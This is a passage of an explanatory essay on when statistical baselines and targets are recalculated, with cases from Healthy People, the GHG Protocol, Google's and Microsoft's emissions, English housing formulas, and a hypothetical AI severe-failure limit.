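### Recalculate after defined changes

Healthy People, a US government programme, sets national health targets for each decade. Its statisticians sometimes find that a baseline was wrong. *Baseline and Target revisions*, from the National Center for Health Statistics, lists six possible reasons for changing the baselines published in 2000, such as a new method of calculation or more recent data for some groups.

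When a baseline changes, the programme normally recalculates the target with the method that first produced it. ODPHP's *Check out Healthy People 2030's target-setting tools and target-setting methods publication*, from the office that runs the programme, gives six methods. Suppose the baseline for a disease was 20% of adults and a better survey raises it to 25%. Four of the methods would give:

| Method | Target from the old baseline | Target from the new baseline |
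|---|---|---|
| Improve by 10 percent | 18% | 22.5% |
| Improve by 2 percentage points | 18% | 23% |
| Maintain the baseline | 20% | 25% |
| Match another national programme's target of 18% | 18% | 18% |

The first three targets describe an amount of progress, so they should change when the starting point changes. The fourth is justified independently of the starting point, so a better survey is no reason to change it. A programme that recorded only "18%" could not tell ten years later which kind of target it had set.

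The rule covers errors in the baseline but doesn't extend to forecasts that things will get worse. According to slides from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC, 2021), a target should improve on the baseline or at least maintain it, even for a problem, such as obesity, that experts expect to get worse. Otherwise a programme meant to reduce obesity could meet its target while obesity rose.

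Recalculating the baseline can still fail. If the new survey uses a different question, statisticians need a period in which both surveys ran, or they can't tell what the old baseline would have been with the new question. Nor should every small revision lead to a recalculation, because a target that changes that often is hard to plan for.

### When a company must recalculate its base year

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, whose manual for countries came up at the beginning, also publishes the standard that most large companies use to count emissions. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group Full TWG Meeting #5* (2026) summarises the current rules. A company must recalculate its base-year emissions after any of these changes, if the effect is significant:

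- It buys, merges with or sells a business, or moves an activity that causes emissions into or out of the company.
- It adopts a better method of calculation or more accurate data.
- It discovers an error, or several small ones that add up.

A company must not recalculate its baseline because it has grown or shrunk. Climate Leaders, a former EPA programme for companies, also had this rule and defined such "organic" growth to include higher output, a different mix of products, and new sites.

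Suppose a company emitted 10 million tonnes in its base year and buys a competitor that emitted 2 million tonnes that year. The purchase raises the company's emissions but not the world's, because the competitor's factories were already running. Adding 2 million tonnes to the company's base-year figure keeps the comparison fair. If the company builds a new factory instead, the base-year total stays at 10 million because the factory did not exist that year.

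A company sometimes can't find the old data, for example because it bought a small firm that kept no emissions records. It then has to estimate the firm's past emissions, perhaps from fuel bills or revenue. If that is impossible, it may need a later base year. Among the experts revising the standard, 10 of 17 preferred revenue-based estimates when a purchased firm had no records of emissions or activity, and 7 did not.

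The current standard also lets each company decide how large a change is significant. In preliminary votes, 40 of 47 members of the working group wanted the standard to include a specific threshold, and most of a smaller subgroup supported 5%, applied separately to a company's own emissions, its purchased energy and its supply chain. The subgroup voted 11 to 0, with one abstention, to add up all the changes before comparing them with the threshold. Otherwise, three acquisitions that each added 2% would not trigger a recalculation.

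The working group also voted 41 to 2 to end an option called the rolling base year, in which the base year moves forward at regular intervals. This option can hide a large total increase behind many small ones, as can comparing each AI model with its predecessor. None of these votes is final, and the timetable in GHG Protocol (2026) listed meetings into November to review the revised text.

### Google's and Microsoft's emissions

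Google and Microsoft set their climate targets before the recent growth in AI, and both now run far more data centres. Google aims to halve its emissions by 2030. Microsoft aims to cut its supply-chain emissions by more than half and its other emissions to nearly zero, then remove more carbon from the air than it still emits. The table uses each company's own definition of the emissions its target covers.

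| | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Base year | 2019 | Fiscal year 2020 |
| Latest year | 2025 | Fiscal year 2025 |
| Emissions compared with the base year | +81% | +58% |
| Electricity use compared with the base year | About 3.5 times | 3.4 times |

The 81% comes from ESG Dive, a news site on corporate sustainability. To get from 81% above its 2019 level to half that level, Google would have to cut emissions by 72% in five years, or about 23% a year. According to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026), they rose by 18% in 2025, the largest yearly increase Google has reported.

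Most of the growth came from making chips and servers and building data centres. Google's sustainability chief, Brandt (2026), reports in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that supply-chain emissions rose 25% in 2025, while emissions from Google's own operations fell 2% even though it used 37% more electricity. Google buys a lot of clean power, but many of its suppliers in Asia depend on electricity grids with little of it.

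Microsoft followed the recalculation rule when it bought the games company Activision Blizzard in October 2023. It added Activision's emissions to earlier years too, so the purchase doesn't appear as a sudden increase in emissions. It doesn't adjust earlier years for the data centres it builds, since those are organic growth.

If growth did count as a reason to recalculate, Google's target would require only a small cut from its current emissions. Suppose Google scaled its 2019 emissions up in line with its electricity use. The base year would then be 3.5 times as high, and the target, which is half the base year, would be 1.75 times the real 2019 level. Google's emissions have nearly doubled to 1.81 times that level, so it would need to cut them by only 3%.

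A comparison with a forecast would be even more favourable to Google. Brandt estimates that Google's 2025 emissions would have been five times larger without efficient equipment and clean energy, so they are already 80% below that scenario. The estimate may reasonably measure what those efforts achieved, but the emissions in the scenario grow with every data centre Google builds.

One reasonable objection to counting all growth against the company is that its growth may replace less efficient work elsewhere. Google's data centres use 0.09 units of electricity for cooling and other overheads for every unit that goes to computing, compared with an industry average of 0.54. If another business moves its computing from an average data centre to Google, the total electricity needed falls from 1.54 units to 1.09, or 29%. Google's emissions may still rise, because it now does work that someone else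 used to do. A limit on Google's total can count that increase but leave out the savings elsewhere, just as a limit on airline emissions can leave out the driving that flights replace.

But Google attributes its growth mainly to AI, much of which is new activity and doesn't replace work in older data centres. Its published figures don't show how much computing has moved from less efficient competitors. If Google can estimate that amount, it could publish it next to the total. The target should still cover the total, because Google chose to halve its emissions and also chose how many data centres to build. When it set the target, it knew it was growing, even if it didn't know how fast AI would grow.

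Google now describes its 2030 goals as intentionally aspirational. It also says the growth of AI should not be a reason to lower its standards, and keeping the 2019 baseline is consistent with that.

### Freeze the baseline on purpose

In 2018, the British government introduced a formula for how many homes each council in England should plan for. It took the official projection of household growth over the next ten years and increased it where homes were expensive compared with local earnings:

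homes a year = household growth a year × (1 + 0.25 × (price-to-earnings ratio − 4) ÷ 4)

If a district expected 600 new households a year and the average home cost eight times local earnings, it had to plan for 600 × 1.25 = 750 homes a year. A cap limited large increases.

The formula used household projections based on 2014 data. In September 2018 the Office for National Statistics published projections based on 2016 data, which showed much slower growth. Using them would have lowered the total for England from about 269,000 homes a year to about 213,000. The government wanted to build 300,000 and decided to keep using the 2014-based projections.

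The government argued that the housing shortage was partly responsible for the low projections. When young adults can't afford a home, they stay with their parents or share with friends, and statisticians count fewer households. If planners assume this will continue, they provide fewer homes, and even fewer young people can move out. The new projections made this more likely, because their trends in household formation came only from the 2001 and 2011 censuses, while those in the older projections went back to 1971. The government also wanted to spare councils from redoing their plans every two years.

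Councils and countryside campaigners replied that the government had chosen the older figures because they gave the result it wanted. The new projections also took account of lower expected births, migration and life expectancy, none of which had much to do with the shortage. Some councils had to consider building on protected land around cities for households that were no longer included in the latest official statistics.

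Both sides were partly right, because the new projections combined two kinds of change. The government had good reason to ignore a fall in household formation that its policy was meant to reverse, but much less reason to ignore better population data, because freezing a baseline also preserves its errors. In Coventry, for example, the official estimate for 2020 was about 379,000 people, but the 2021 census found only about 345,000. Campaigners had warned for years that the estimates still counted students who had left the city.

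In December 2024 a new government dropped household projections altogether. The current formula starts with 0.8% of the existing homes in the area:

homes a year = 0.008 × existing homes × (1 + 0.95 × (price-to-earnings ratio − 5) ÷ 5)

The second part applies only where the ratio is above 5. A district with 100,000 homes and a ratio of 8 must plan for 800 × 1.57 = 1,256 homes a year. The total for England is about 370,000.

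The number of existing homes is easy to measure and rarely needs large corrections, and it doesn't fall when a shortage keeps young adults from setting up their own households. But it reflects where people lived in the past rather than where they will want to live, so critics object that the formula can require many homes in places with little demand. Under the new method, a council that builds more homes also gets a slightly higher target the next time, though the price adjustment may offset this if the new homes make housing cheaper.

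### Set a review date or a trigger

When the government froze the 2014 projections, it promised to review the formula within 18 months. In August 2020 it proposed a replacement, but many of its own MPs objected to the numbers for their areas. That December the government kept the 2014 projections and raised the requirement for the 20 largest cities and towns by 35%. The review happened roughly on time but left the old data in use for another four years.

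Other reviews, like the US Treasury's review of the $10,000 threshold for cash reports, run years late, and the old number stays in force. An expiry date, like the one on the $1,000 threshold in parts of Texas and New Mexico, at least forces officials to decide whether to renew it.

An expiry date doesn't guarantee a good decision, though. For twelve years, whenever one of its Medicare postponements was about to run out, Congress passed another. A review probably works best if the rule states in advance what the reviewers must examine, and if neither side wants to keep the interim number forever.

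A trigger based on an event, such as the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's proposed 5% threshold, can respond faster than one based on a date. Healthy People also allows changes mid-decade. ODPHP's *About Objectives* explains that tags on its website show when the programme added, revised or archived an objective, so readers can see that the list of targets has changed.

### When should a target move?

The cases suggest moving the target when the measurement or scope has changed, and leaving it alone when the change is something the target was meant to restrain. In either case, the old and new series should be published together.

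Some baseline changes are real but unrelated to the target's purpose. India's food programme was never meant to restrain population growth, so its limit should change with the population. Setting the limit as a share of the population, or indexing it to population, would do this.

| What changed | Example | What to do with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | A census corrects Coventry's population | Recalculate it with the original method |
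| Scope | Microsoft buys Activision | Add the same activity to the base year |
| Something the target was meant to restrain | Google builds data centres | Leave it alone |
| Something outside the target's purpose | India's population grows | Let it follow a share or index agreed in advance |

The rule shows whether a number still measures what it was meant to measure, but it can't make anyone act on the result. Medicare's formula correctly did not raise its target when doctors provided more services, because Congress wanted to limit that growth. But Congress was never willing to impose the cuts it required.

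The hardest cases combine several kinds of change, so it helps to publish both series. Microsoft had lowered its reported emissions by buying certificates for renewable electricity from existing projects. It stopped in February 2025 because it considered other purchases more useful for the climate. Its total reported emissions rose by 25% in fiscal year 2025, and Facilities Dive reports that the company attributed the increase mainly to new data centres and the end of these certificates.

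Microsoft also publishes what its electricity would emit at the average rate of the local grids, without credit for any clean power that it buys. Using those figures for its electricity in every year removes most of the effect of the certificates:

| Increase in Microsoft's total emissions | With credit for clean power, as reported | Without that credit |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2024 to 2025 | 25% | 14% |
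| Fiscal year 2020 to 2025 | 58% | 77% |

Microsoft's emissions therefore grew less suddenly in the latest year than the headline suggests, but they have grown more since the base year. Neither column is simply correct. The second excludes any reductions from long-term contracts that may have paid for new wind and solar farms, and it still includes a smaller item, for fuel production, that depends on clean-power purchases.

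Ordinary revisions can also distort comparisons between years. Microsoft's *2025 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2025) put emissions in fiscal year 2024 at 23.4% above the base year, but the figures published a year later imply 25.9%. Comparing the original 23.4% with the latest 58% would slightly overstate one year's growth.

Google's total depends on which emissions it counts. Trellis' *Google isn't abandoning its 2030 goal despite another big emissions increase* puts Google's 2024 emissions at 11.5 million tonnes under the definition used for its target, and at 15.2 million when the emissions excluded by that definition are added. For 2025, the figures in Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* add up to 18.8 million tonnes for Google's parent company, Alphabet. That is about 24% more than the wider 2024 total as first published, while the emissions that count towards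 the target rose by 18%. Google may have good reasons to exclude purchases it can hardly influence, but readers need both totals to see whether the excluded emissions are growing faster.

### An example for an AI failure rate

The following application to AI is the author's own, with invented numbers. No company is known to use this rule.

Suppose an AI system answered 1 billion queries last year, and its developer estimates that 200 answers were severe failures, such as usable instructions for making a weapon. The developer promises to halve that number to at most 100 expected failures a year. The target limits the number of failures rather than the rate because most of the people at risk don't use the system.

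It tests a new model on 60 million queries, chosen to resemble real use, and finds no severe failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate is then probably no higher than 1 in 20 million. This is enough for a certain amount of use:

100 failures × 20 million queries per failure = 2 billion queries a year

The developer should therefore repeat its testing before use reaches 2 billion queries a year. It would be sensible to start when the latest month's queries, multiplied by 12, reach 1.6 billion. If use doubles every year, that leaves nearly four months to finish the new test. To allow 4 billion queries, the developer would need 120 million trials without a failure. The first 60 million can count towards these if neither the model nor the mix of queries has changed. After a major update, the developer has to start again, whatever the level of use.

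If the new test isn't finished in time, or the model fails it, the developer must hold use at 2 billion queries until it has a safer model. Without this condition, the trigger would be another deadline the developer could miss without consequences.

The decision rule then determines which changes affect the limit of 100:

- Use grows to 4 billion queries because the system is popular. The limit stays at 100, so the permitted rate falls from 1 in 20 million to 1 in 40 million.
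- A better detector finds that last year's answers included 300 severe failures, not 200. The developer promised to halve the number, so the limit becomes 150. It must also run the new detector on the answers from its 60 million trials, which may turn out to include failures.
- The developer buys a competitor whose system had 60 severe failures last year. With the original count of 200, the baseline becomes 260 and the limit 130. If the competitor's users simply switch to the developer's system, that is organic growth and the limit stays at 100.

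In the second case, suppose the developer had chosen 100 as the most failures it would accept, not as half of last year's count. Finding more failures in the old answers would then be no reason to raise the limit. The developer should therefore publish its reason for the limit along with the number. After any recalculation, it should report failures under both the old and new detectors for at least a year, so that outsiders can see how much of the change comes from the model.
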